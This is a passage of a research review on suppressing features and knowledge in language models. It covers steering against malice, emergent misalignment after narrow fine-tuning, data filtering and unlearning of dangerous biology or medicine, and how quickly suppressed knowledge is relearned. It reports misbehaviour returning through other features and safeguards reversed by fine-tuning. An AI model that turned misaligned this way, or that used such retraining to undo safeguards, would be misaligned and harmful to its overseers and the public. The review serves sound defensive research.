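Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on malicious answers. An AI judge then scored its malice at 91.7 out of 100. When they used the vector during training, the score was 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. The method also substantially reduced malice in models that had already learned it. When the researchers removed the part of the training signal that lay along the vector, the protection became weaker but didn't disappear, so the calculation doesn't fully explain the effect.

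One test of whether the protection was selective used malicious answers rewritten in capital letters. Without the vector, the fine-tuned model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. At ε = 2 the figure was 50.8%, and from ε = 3 upward the vector blocked both the capitals and nearly all the malice. So a setting strong enough to keep out the trait can also keep out a harmless habit that appears in the same examples. The method had little effect on some traits. The score for making things up fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

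Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested the method independently in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice. Across four such datasets, preventative steering reduced emergent misalignment by 97% on average in the 7-billion-parameter model. It also made some of the narrow training less effective. For bad legal advice, steering cut the share of test answers showing the trained behaviour from 23% to 4%.

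The researchers tested whether a model could learn harmless new tasks with the malice vector switched on, which is closer to measuring adaptability than general capability. They didn't use a broad exam such as MMLU. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| New task | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped (hardest level) | 0 | 37.7 | 39.2 |
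| Reading questions in Faroese | 0 | 41.6 | 48.8 |
| School mathematics by reinforcement learning, weak vector | 66.3 | 90.7 | 66.0 |
| School mathematics by reinforcement learning, strong vector | 66.3 | 90.7 | 38.3 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the steering vector did no harm. In reinforcement learning, a weak vector prevented any improvement and a strong one left the model much worse than before. This is probably because steering makes good answers rare, which leaves little to reward, and because whatever the model does learn depends on a vector that is later removed. The mathematics test used only a 3-billion-parameter model and 100 questions over three runs, but the drop is far too large to be noise. A method based on a similar idea, in which the training prompt asks the model to misbehave, left accuracy at 91.0%.

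### Fine-tuning with a concept switched off

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, does the reverse. Developers identify directions for an unwanted concept and set the activity along them to zero throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to solve the task without the concept. They switch the concept back on afterwards. In the thermometer example, this produces the model with weights (1, 0), which doesn't depend on x2 even after x2 is restored. Mu and Chen mention gender bias as one of the unintended generalisations the method can suppress.

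Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, compared switching features off during fine-tuning with switching them off at run time. He fine-tuned models of up to 3 billion parameters on insecure code labelled with warnings not to use it. Despite the warnings, the models wrote the insecure code in 76.7% of test outputs, up from 16.7% before fine-tuning. Setting four related autoencoder features to zero while a model ran didn't help, as 88% of outputs were still insecure. When he switched the same features off during fine-tuning, none of the outputs were insecure.

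Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, showed only "modest degradation", but Enkhbayar gives no figure. He also doesn't report the effect of the same extra fine-tuning with the features left on, so the improvement may partly come from the additional training. The contrast with run-time ablation still makes sense, because run-time ablation leaves every other route to the behaviour in place, while training can change the weights those routes use.

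### When other features take over

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise features instead of switching them off. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice and found 20 autoencoder features that could both produce and reverse the resulting misbehaviour. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss. For a feature that rises with misbehaviour, the term is

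λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ its activation in the original. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature. For features that fall with misbehaviour, the signs are reversed.

Penalising selected features cut emergent misalignment by 93%, averaged over six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. Penalising randomly chosen features did not have this effect. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow training task fell by about 4%. With very strong penalties in the financial case, misaligned answers fell from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent.

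These results came after one pass through the data. When training continued, the misbehaviour gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether later layers had learned to work around the blocked features, but the misbehaviour also returned when they froze those layers. It vanished when they replaced the activity at the penalised layer with the original model's, so the cause lay at that layer or before it. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could steer the misbehaviour. Penalising these as well as the original set kept it lower.

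This is a failure for a developer who wants the behaviour gone, but it is also evidence against premise 3, that later training cannot easily restore what was lost. Training rebuilt a function even while a penalty suppressed the features that normally carry it. A useful ability that someone suppressed by accident might therefore also recover, as long as later data reward it and the information is still in the network.

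### Misleading cues and changed data

Suppression can make a model more robust. The network that classified waterbirds by their backgrounds did much better once researchers replaced the backgrounds with grey, and suppressing a background feature inside the network should help for the same reason. The thermometer example shows when to expect this. Suppose training starts from (0, 0), the developers suspect x2, and someone then moves the thermometers into different rooms.

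| Treatment of x2 | Error before the move | Error after, if y = x1 | Error after, if y = x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Switched off only when the model runs | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Switched off during training | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppressing x2, whether at run time or during training, helps if x2 was misleading and hurts if it wasn't. Switching it off only at run time also damages ordinary performance, because the remaining weight of 1/2 was set for a model with two inputs. Training with x2 off corrects that weight, which increases both the gain if x2 was misleading and the loss if it wasn't.

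Mu and Chen trained models to predict from hospital discharge notes which patients would die within 30 days. A model can exploit templates, separators and standard phrases in the notes that carry no information about the patient. Suppressing the features for these artefacts during training gave better predictions than ordinary fine-tuning of the same networks. The test notes came from the same collection as the training notes, so the result shows that the model didn't need the artefacts there, but it doesn't show that the model would predict well on notes with another hospital's templates.

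*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trains image networks to rely on a list of relevant concepts instead of misleading cues, did test changed data. Accuracy reached 27.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that mislead standard classifiers, and 48.5% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. Both results were the highest in the comparison. But the gains depended on the list. Accuracy fell to 25.1% and 44.9% when the researchers loosened the rules for including a concept, and it also fell when they made the rules much stricter.

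Whether a feature is misleading depends on the task. Knowledge of what is believable can mislead a model that is checking an argument's validity, but the model needs that knowledge to answer factual questions. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering to suppress an argument's content, so that a model judges validity regardless of whether the conclusion is believable. On a measure that penalises bias towards believable conclusions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.0 in English with steering and 81.7 with prompts to reason step by step. As steering grew stronger, performance on formal logic often held up, but performance on factual questions fell sharply.

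The effect of suppressing a feature also depends on whether the model can use other features to recognise the same thing. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, suppressed a "tower" feature in a small image classifier. Accuracy fell for petrol pumps, some of which are old and column-shaped, but hardly changed for churches, which the network could also recognise by features such as stained glass. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar weakness where a model relied mostly on a few features. Zeroing the 500 most important features cut action-recognition accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%.

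Ordinary test scores can hide this fragility. When Flovik gradually suppressed the main feature for churches, accuracy stayed steady and then dropped sharply past a threshold. Before that point, suppression presumably narrowed the gap between the correct class's score and the others without changing which was highest. A model in that state passes its usual tests but has a smaller margin for error on an unusual picture.

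Yang and colleagues found a related problem when they tuned steering on English prompts and tested it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. With the 2-billion-parameter model, the intended effect usually carried over, but answers lost more relevance than in English for 11 of 13 methods. For one simple method, which adds the difference between two average activations, the drop in relevance grew from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the other languages, on a two-point scale. These experiments added concepts, so the results may not hold for suppression, but a developer who measures side effects only on familiar prompts could underestimate them.

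Suppression is thus most likely to improve robustness when the cue will stay unreliable, its direction overlaps little with those of useful concepts, and the model can retrain on other evidence for the same answer. Developers can measure the overlap and check for other evidence, but they have to predict whether the cue will stay unreliable in future data, as in premise 4.

### Learning after suppression

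Most of these studies test the suppressed model without training it further. Kaczér and colleagues come closest to testing adaptability, but they measured learning while the vector was on. *BLOCK-EM* extends training only on the same narrow data, with the penalty still active. It is hard to find a study that suppresses a feature during fine-tuning, removes the intervention, and then measures how well the model learns something unrelated.

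Run-time ablation doesn't change the weights, so once developers stop ablating, the model can learn exactly as well as before. If they keep ablating during later training, the model can't use the ablated direction and must find another way to represent the concept.

When a method suppresses a feature by changing the weights, the feature might still be present but unused, like x2 in the thermometer model, or it might have faded because the network reorganised its earlier layers. We can't tell which happened from a score on MMLU or HumanEval, because the model doesn't learn during either test.

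A direct test would be to fine-tune two copies of a model on the same data, suppressing a feature in one of them, and then lift the suppression. Both copies would then train on two new tasks under the same budget, one that needs the suppressed feature and one that doesn't. If the suppressed copy learns more slowly only on the task that needs the feature, the damage is limited to that feature, and developers can weigh it against the benefit of suppression. If it learns both tasks more slowly, suppression has damaged the model's general ability to learn. The test would also need a third copy with a random direction suppressed, since any disturbance during fine-tuning might slow later learning a little.

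## Keeping knowledge out of a model during pretraining

Developers can also try to stop a model from learning something in the first place. They have the strongest reason to do this with *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and retrain. If such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developers want the relevant knowledge to be missing and slow to relearn. Slow learning in one domain is then the goal, so researchers measure relearning directly, along with any damage to the model's other knowledge.

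### Filtering documents and tokens

In *document filtering*, developers score each training document by how much it concerns the excluded domain and discard those above a threshold. But one document can contain both wanted and unwanted text. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from short French phrases inside English documents. To keep the French out by filtering documents, its developers would have had to discard the English around it.

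*Token filtering* targets only the unwanted phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested two versions in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. *Loss masking* leaves the unwanted tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Token removal* also replaces them with a placeholder, which keeps them out of the input.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to exclude medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the nearest subject. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did. Their largest model with token removal predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and their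 scores fell slightly in biology but not noticeably in other subjects.

### Side effects in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) worked at a larger scale, pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and filtering out documents related to biological threats. They measured the effect with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Their strong filter removed the 8 to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. A weaker version used a classifier to keep some of these documents in the last stage of training.

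When a model had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives, accuracy on the threat questions fell from 36.3% without filtering to 24.4% with the strong filter, about the same as guessing. The average score on four general tests was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weaker one. The largest drop was 1.7 points on MMLU, the broad exam.

The weaker filter's apparent improvement is probably noise. Nearly all of it came from Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, on which the unfiltered model scored 47.1% in this comparison but 51.9% elsewhere in the paper. Still, the results rule out a large drop in general performance from filtering at this scale.

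Filtering could do more harm when data are scarce. O'Brien and colleagues had enough text to make up for what they discarded by going through the rest only slightly more than once. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies training with plenty of computation and little data, and finds that "the best data filter is no data filter". Large models in these experiments benefited even from text that developers would normally reject as poor. The filters selected text by quality, not topic, so this is only indirect evidence about excluding a domain.

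The filtered models still did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Filtering had kept out the facts but left the ability to read and apply them, so the models lost much less adaptability than their low exam scores suggest.

### Unlearning after pretraining

*Unlearning* tries to take knowledge out of a finished model. A common method is *Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU), which fine-tunes the model to scramble its internal activity on the excluded domain. If h is a layer's activity, h₀ its activity before unlearning and u a fixed random direction, the loss is

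‖h(excluded text) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

The first term pushes activity on excluded text toward a meaningless vector of length c, and the second keeps activity on other text unchanged. The number α sets the balance between them.

Unlearned models can show less of the excluded knowledge than filtered ones, but they relearn it faster. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, training on medical text erased RMU's effect with about one-thirteenth as many tokens as it took to erase the effect of token removal. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar weakness in *circuit breaking*, a method that redirects a model's activity on excluded text. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles restored the suppressed knowledge but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

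In the thermometer example, unlearning would mostly leave the feature unused, whereas filtering would keep it from forming. Circuit breaking also impaired the models' ability to use a passage in the prompt, which may be desirable in a safeguard. But this means circuit breaking was both easier to reverse by training than filtering and more disruptive to learning from context.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

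Filtering depends on labels, and the classifiers that assign them make mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let the model train on the domain that filtering would exclude, but confine what it learns from that domain to a small set of parameters, which they delete afterwards. They call the method *selective gradient masking*.

The method lets text that clearly belongs to the excluded domain change only the reserved parameters. For some of the remaining text, it sets the reserved parameters to zero, so the model learns to predict that text without them. Everything else, including text with uncertain labels, trains the whole network. Unlabelled examples of the excluded domain then tend to change mostly the reserved parameters, because those parameters already handle that kind of text.

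Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes by training a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the excluded language. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. The share that escaped was smaller in larger models, though the largest model in this test had 64 million parameters.

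They then excluded biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, and compared gradient masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Even the weak filter, which kept the articles on those three neighbouring subjects, left the model worse at them than an unfiltered model. Gradient masking reduced performance on them more than the weak filter did and less than the strict one, and it left the model worse at biology than either filter did.

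Gradient masking reduced general performance about as much as training with 5 or 6% less computation would. Strict and weak filtering both slightly improved general knowledge, because the saved computation went to training on the remaining articles. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens after gradient masking or strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering and 13 million after RMU.

This approach has an advantage if developers can't tell which knowledge later tasks will need. One training run produces two models, one with the reserved parameters and one without, so developers can keep the complete version for trusted users such as medical researchers. If they filtered the training data instead, they would have to train a second model to have both versions.

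### Suppression steps during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering. They trained models against the excluded domain while the models were still learning everything else. The models had 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. Like Rathi and Radford, they excluded medicine and treated biology as the domain closest to it.

The researchers first filtered out the 20% of the training text that scored highest for medical content. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one *suppression step* on the most medical of the removed documents. This step runs gradient descent in reverse, changing the weights to make the model worse at predicting that text. These steps add about 2% to the computation.

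Glarou and Jaggi tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on medical research text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows the results for the largest models. Losses are differences from the unfiltered model, measured before relearning. *Task loss* is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the correct answers to exam questions.

| Method | General loss | General task loss | Biology task loss | Medical task loss | Tokens to relearn medicine (millions) |
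|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 |

Relearning took about 20 times as many tokens with suppression as after filtering alone. RMU left the model even worse at medical questions before relearning, but increased the number of tokens needed by only about half. A model's performance before relearning is therefore a poor guide to how many tokens relearning will take.

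A task loss of +0.59 means the model gives each token of a correct biology answer, on average, about 55% of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it. With filtering alone the figure is 64%, so the filter caused most of the damage to biology performance. For medical answers, suppression cut the probability to under 2% of the unfiltered model's, compared with 28% for filtering alone.

These effects barely change general loss, which Glarou and Jaggi measured on text that had passed the filter. That text contains little of the material closest to medicine. In one experiment, they let the smallest model's suppression steps and ordinary steps share the training algorithm's running averages of past slopes. Loss on biology papers then rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57, which means the model had lost biology. General loss stayed within 0.01 of what it had been, so a developer who checked only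 general loss would have missed the damage. Sharing the averages also didn't make medicine harder to relearn.

### Why neighbouring knowledge suffers

Some of the damage comes from the filter's mistakes. Glarou and Jaggi set their threshold low enough to catch 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. For every 100 medical documents in the data, the filter therefore also discarded about 120 others, many of them presumably on subjects close to medicine. Better classifiers would reduce this loss but not eliminate it, since a document about cell division is relevant to both biology and medicine.

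Suppression adds a second kind of damage, because medicine and biology rely on some of the same features. Suppose the model's medical predictions have strength 0.6s + 0.8m, where s is a feature that biology also uses and m is specific to medicine, and its biology predictions have strength s. A suppression step that lowers medical strength by 0.1 changes s by −0.06 and m by −0.08, so biology strength falls by 0.06. Ordinary training on biology then restores s, but medical strength remains 0.064 lower because nothing in the filtered data restores m.

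Early in training, the model may not yet have a separate medical feature, so medicine and biology both depend on s alone. A suppression step that lowers medicine by 0.1 then lowers biology by 0.1 too, and training that restores biology also restores medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi suggest that this is why early suppression is less effective in small models, which may need more of their training to develop separate features. They compared suppression from the start of training with suppression that began 60% of the way through, at roughly equal general loss. Relearning was 83% as hard after the early start as after the late start at 113 million parameters, 60% as hard at 224 million and 85% as hard at 521 million.

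These figures don't show a steady trend. The early start also did less damage to biology at all three sizes, whereas the shared-feature explanation predicts more damage. The late starts used more frequent suppression steps, which complicates the comparison. Nobody has looked inside these models to see when the features separate. The explanation is plausible but has little direct support.

There is better evidence that suppression does more damage the closer a subject is to medicine. At every model size, suppression harmed predictions on biology papers most in fields such as immunology and neuroscience, and less in the rest of biology. It harmed predictions on general text least.

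### How the trade-off changes with size

Larger models got more resistance for less damage. In the table, the relearning cost is relative to document filtering at the same size.

| Parameters (millions) | General loss with suppression | Biology task loss, filtering alone | Biology task loss, with suppression | Relearning cost with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | +0.02 | +0.49 | +1.01 | 3.1 times |
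| 224 | +0.03 | +0.30 | +0.73 | 4.1 times |
| 521 | +0.04 | +0.40 | +0.70 | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 | +0.01 | +0.44 | +0.59 | 20.4 times |

Suppression added damage to biology beyond the filter's, and this added damage fell from 0.52 in the smallest model to 0.15 in the largest. Part of the final drop, at the largest size, may be due to the weaker suppression steps Glarou and Jaggi used there. They also pretrained each model only once.

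A separate experiment on the three smaller sizes varied the strength of suppression. At first, increasing the strength made relearning much slower with only a small rise in general loss. Beyond some strength, general loss kept rising but resistance to relearning improved little. This limit was higher in larger models, which also achieved more resistance for the same rise in general loss. Extra capacity may let a model keep medicine more separate from neighbouring subjects, but four sizes up to about 1 billion parameters are a weak basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger.

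### How hard relearning was

Even with the twentyfold difference, the largest suppressed model needed only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of what it had seen in pretraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly easy recovery in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering out viral proteins largely preserved performance on other proteins, and this selective effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. But even for the largest models, recovery took only about 80 dollars' worth of computing.

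O'Brien and colleagues found much greater resistance. After up to 300 million tokens of related text, their filtered models still performed substantially worse than the unfiltered one on questions about biological threats. The studies used different domains, models, training procedures and measures, so these numbers aren't directly comparable. The difference in measures matters because a model can quickly learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers, but probably takes longer to learn specific facts.

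Glarou and Jaggi's own results also show that matching an unfiltered model's text prediction overstates how much medicine a model has relearned. When the 521-million-parameter model with suppression had caught up on medical text, its task loss on medical questions was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's. After filtering alone, the remaining gap was 1.54.

Relearning also damaged other knowledge. By the time the suppressed model had caught up on medical text, its general task loss had risen from +0.28 to +0.71 and its biology task loss from +0.80 to +1.18. The model trained only with filtering ended at +0.15 and +0.66. It needed far less fine-tuning, so it had less opportunity to lose other knowledge. A developer who later wanted to restore the suppressed model's medical knowledge would also lose some performance in other subjects.

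These results are mixed evidence for premise 3, that later training cannot easily restore what was lost. Suppression during pretraining can make one domain much slower to learn, which is the effect the worry describes. But Glarou and Jaggi had to train against that domain deliberately to get a large effect, and even then the model recovered its text prediction with little data. They also did not fine-tune their models on an unrelated subject such as law, so it remains unknown whether suppression slows learning in general.

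### When toxic data made correction easier

Excluding data can also leave a model without a feature that developers need later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, made this case for toxic language. Their argument starts from superposition, which forces some features to overlap. They define the *entanglement* of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

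E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other features j

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. If a feature's entanglement is 0, developers can suppress it without affecting the others. In a tiny network with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and they became less so as Li and colleagues added examples of them. A model that has seen little toxic text might therefore have no direction for toxicity that is separate from its other features.

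They tested this on models with 1 billion parameters. They trained every model on the same clean web text but varied how much they added from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, from none to 25% of the total. Probes identified toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of the model with 25% 4chan data than from that of the model with none.

The table compares the clean model with the one trained with 10% toxic data, after several kinds of correction. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and lower is better. *Preference training* teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

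| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | General loss, clean data | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | General loss, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
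| Preference training | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

Pretraining on toxic data made the uncorrected model more toxic, but it also made every correction work better. Weak steering left this model less toxic than strong steering left the clean model, and it raised general loss far less. Above 10% toxic data, steering became less effective but still worked better than in the clean model.

The medium and strong settings raised general loss more in the model with toxic data, whereas a less entangled feature should raise it less. The same setting may have a stronger effect in that model, so comparing results at similar general loss is fairer, and the toxic data still helped in that comparison. Models with a moderate amount of toxic data also scored higher on MMLU, but they had trained on more text in total, which could explain the gain.

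This result is good evidence for premises 1 and 2. The clean training set produced a weaker feature for toxicity, and developers would have wanted that feature later so they could suppress it. The result also complicates the idea that a model is safer if it has never seen bad behaviour.

### Facts and tendencies

To reconcile these findings with their own, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as how a laboratory technique works, because a model can get it only from a small set of documents. Toxicity, they suggest, is a *propensity*, a tendency to respond in a certain way, which a model can piece together from ordinary language. They tested another team's model whose training data had been filtered to remove harmful text. It was only slightly harder to retrain toward harmful answers than an unfiltered model, and it was easier to mislead with examples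 in the prompt.

In a more direct comparison, Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So a model can learn to recognise medical questions without having learned medicine, but how well it does so depends on how developers exclude the medical data.

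Rathi and Radford think the task is easy because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a hostile way, so a model can't identify it by its vocabulary. Their explanation also predicts that filtered models will struggle to distinguish one unfamiliar subject from another, and their results matched. Probes on the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. If developers later wanted a filtered model to discuss one of these subjects and decline the other, it would have difficulty telling them apart.

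## How tightly to specify what an aligned model learns

Alignment is harder to specify than a subject to exclude, such as knowledge of biological threats, because developers want a model to behave well in situations that nobody has listed. The model may learn something they didn't intend if they specify too little, but specifying too much may rule out something they would have wanted later.

### Choosing the lessons in each example

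Goodfire proposes to make this choice separately for every piece of training data. Thomas McGrath, the company's chief scientist, described the idea in February 2026 and calls it *intentional design*. He writes that developers must currently either let a model learn everything an example implies or leave the example out.

He illustrates this with a text that does simple mathematics in pirate speech. A model trained on many such texts gets better at mathematics and also starts to talk like a pirate. Developers who want only the mathematics first have to see what the text would teach. Goodfire does this with a sparse autoencoder, whose features people or language models can label. The effect on feature j is roughly

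score_j = average over all tokens of z_j · (d_j · g)

Here g is the change in the layer's activity that would lower the loss fastest, d_j is the feature's direction, and z_j is how active the feature is. Suppose that on one token a mathematics feature has an activation of 2 and d_j·g is 0.3, while a pirate feature has an activation of 1 and d_j·g is 0.5. Multiplying these gives scores of 0.6 and 0.5, so the token trains the pirate feature almost as much as the mathematics feature. In McGrath's example, the text also affected features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with mathematics or pirates.

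A language model could then read the labels and decide what to keep, guided by a user's complaint or a written statement of values. McGrath suggests that it could also reverse a lesson, for example by using pirate texts to remove pirate speech. He expects most of the early benefit to come after pretraining, when a model has already formed most of its features.

He thinks that large networks learn too much from their data, including accidental patterns, and he wants to prevent some of that learning. This is nearly the opposite of the worry about fixed targets. On this view, Premise 1, that a fixed target decides which features training keeps, is at most half of the explanation, because the accidental details of each example matter too.

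### Why removing a direction fails

Subtracting the pirate directions from every update, the obvious way to keep a model from learning pirate speech, works badly. McGrath explains why in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Many parts of a network can produce pirate speech, so if developers block the update at one layer, training changes a later layer instead.

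Blocking updates to one part of a network can delay learning without preventing it, as a model with two weights shows. Let a and b be the amounts of pirate speech that two parts of the network contribute, both starting at 0, and suppose the total that best fits the training texts is 1. The loss is ½(a + b − 1)². With a step size of 0.1, the total comes within 1% of its target after 21 steps. If developers cancel every update to a, b rises towards 1 by itself, and the total gets equally close after 44 steps. Similarly, when researchers penalised the features behind emergent misalignment, the misbehaviour later returned through other features.

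McGrath's alternative is to change what the model has to learn to fit the data. *Inoculation prompting*, for example, adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompt. If the prompt asks the model to talk like a pirate, the model has little to learn from the pirate speech in the answer, and it should speak normally once the request is removed. Preventative steering does the same by adding a vector to the model's activations during training.

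Inoculation prompting applies the same correction to every example. McGrath wants a method that inspects each update and changes only what needs changing. He writes that suitable algorithms exist, but in the interview he gave commercial and safety reasons for not publishing everything. Outsiders therefore can't yet check how well selection by label works, or what else a model fails to learn when the selector blocks a lesson.

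### What the hallucination results measure

In Goodfire's first published demonstration, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, to produce fewer hallucinations, which are false claims presented as fact. Their method uses probes on the model's internal activity as a source of reward, rather than dividing updates into labelled features.

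One probe marks the factual claims in a long answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is false. When that probability is high, the model keeps, withdraws or corrects the claim. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model because of a common concern that training on interpretability signals makes them unreliable. The researchers estimate that checking facts with a larger model and web search would have cost about $344,000 over the first 300 training steps, compared with $3,800 for the probes.

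The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which kept later claims from building on earlier mistakes, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Only 10 came from a change in what the model wrote without monitoring. The original model, with no extra training, also made roughly 30% fewer false claims when the same monitoring system interrupted it.

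Most of the gain therefore came from a system around the model, and the remaining 10 points came from what the model learned in training. It didn't achieve those points by saying less, since it averaged 63.4 factual claims per answer after training and 63.6 before. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, calls the evidence that the company's probes survive training "only a first data point". McGrath also said in the interview that he wouldn't yet use such methods to train a frontier model.

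### Selecting lessons without understanding all of them

One objection to intentional design is that it builds human ideas into a model, when general methods with more computation have usually outperformed hand-built knowledge. McGrath replies that he doesn't want to hard-wire anything. The lessons still come from the data, and another model uses computation to choose among them. Developers could make the filter looser or tighter depending on how well they understand the subject. The thermometer example supports adjusting the filter this way, since forbidding the second reading was worthwhile only when the chance that it would matter later was below 1/4.

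The reply is convincing for pirate speech, which everyone recognises, but less so for features that nobody has labelled correctly. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion, one commenter argues that selection can work only if developers correctly interpret every component of an update, because the unwanted learning otherwise moves into the components they don't understand. Selection may also discard useful lessons that developers don't recognise, and this mistake matters more for the argument about fixed targets.

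Developers need a rule for deciding whether to keep components that have no reliable label. Suppose keeping a component brings a benefit B if it is useful and a harm H if it isn't, and the probability that it is useful is q. Keeping it is worthwhile if q is greater than H/(B + H). This threshold is 0.5 when the harm equals the benefit and 0.9 when the harm is nine times the benefit. A developer who fears a dangerous behaviour should therefore discard almost everything unlabelled, while one who hopes for new science should keep most of it. Both have to estimate q for components they can't interpret, which is the difficulty described in premise 4.

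McGrath accepts that the labels are incomplete. Sparse autoencoders describe single directions, but models represent some concepts as curves or more complicated shapes. So a developer who wants to change how a model handles dates might correct its behaviour for Monday but be unable to do the same for Tuesday until Tuesday appears in the data. Labels can also go out of date, because training changes what the parts of a network do.

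### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Goodfire also hopes to learn new science from models, and that knowledge would probably begin as unlabeled features. Chess offers a way to test whether people can learn such knowledge from a model. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that the best human players lacked.

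Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected and looked for a direction v in its internal activity that satisfied

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step, where z is the activity in the resulting position. From the directions that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours simple concepts. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the search would find ideas it had learned late.

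They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later version in positions involving the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. Next, they kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which eliminated 27.1% of those remaining. Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 passed both tests.

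Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying (%) | Correct after studying (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

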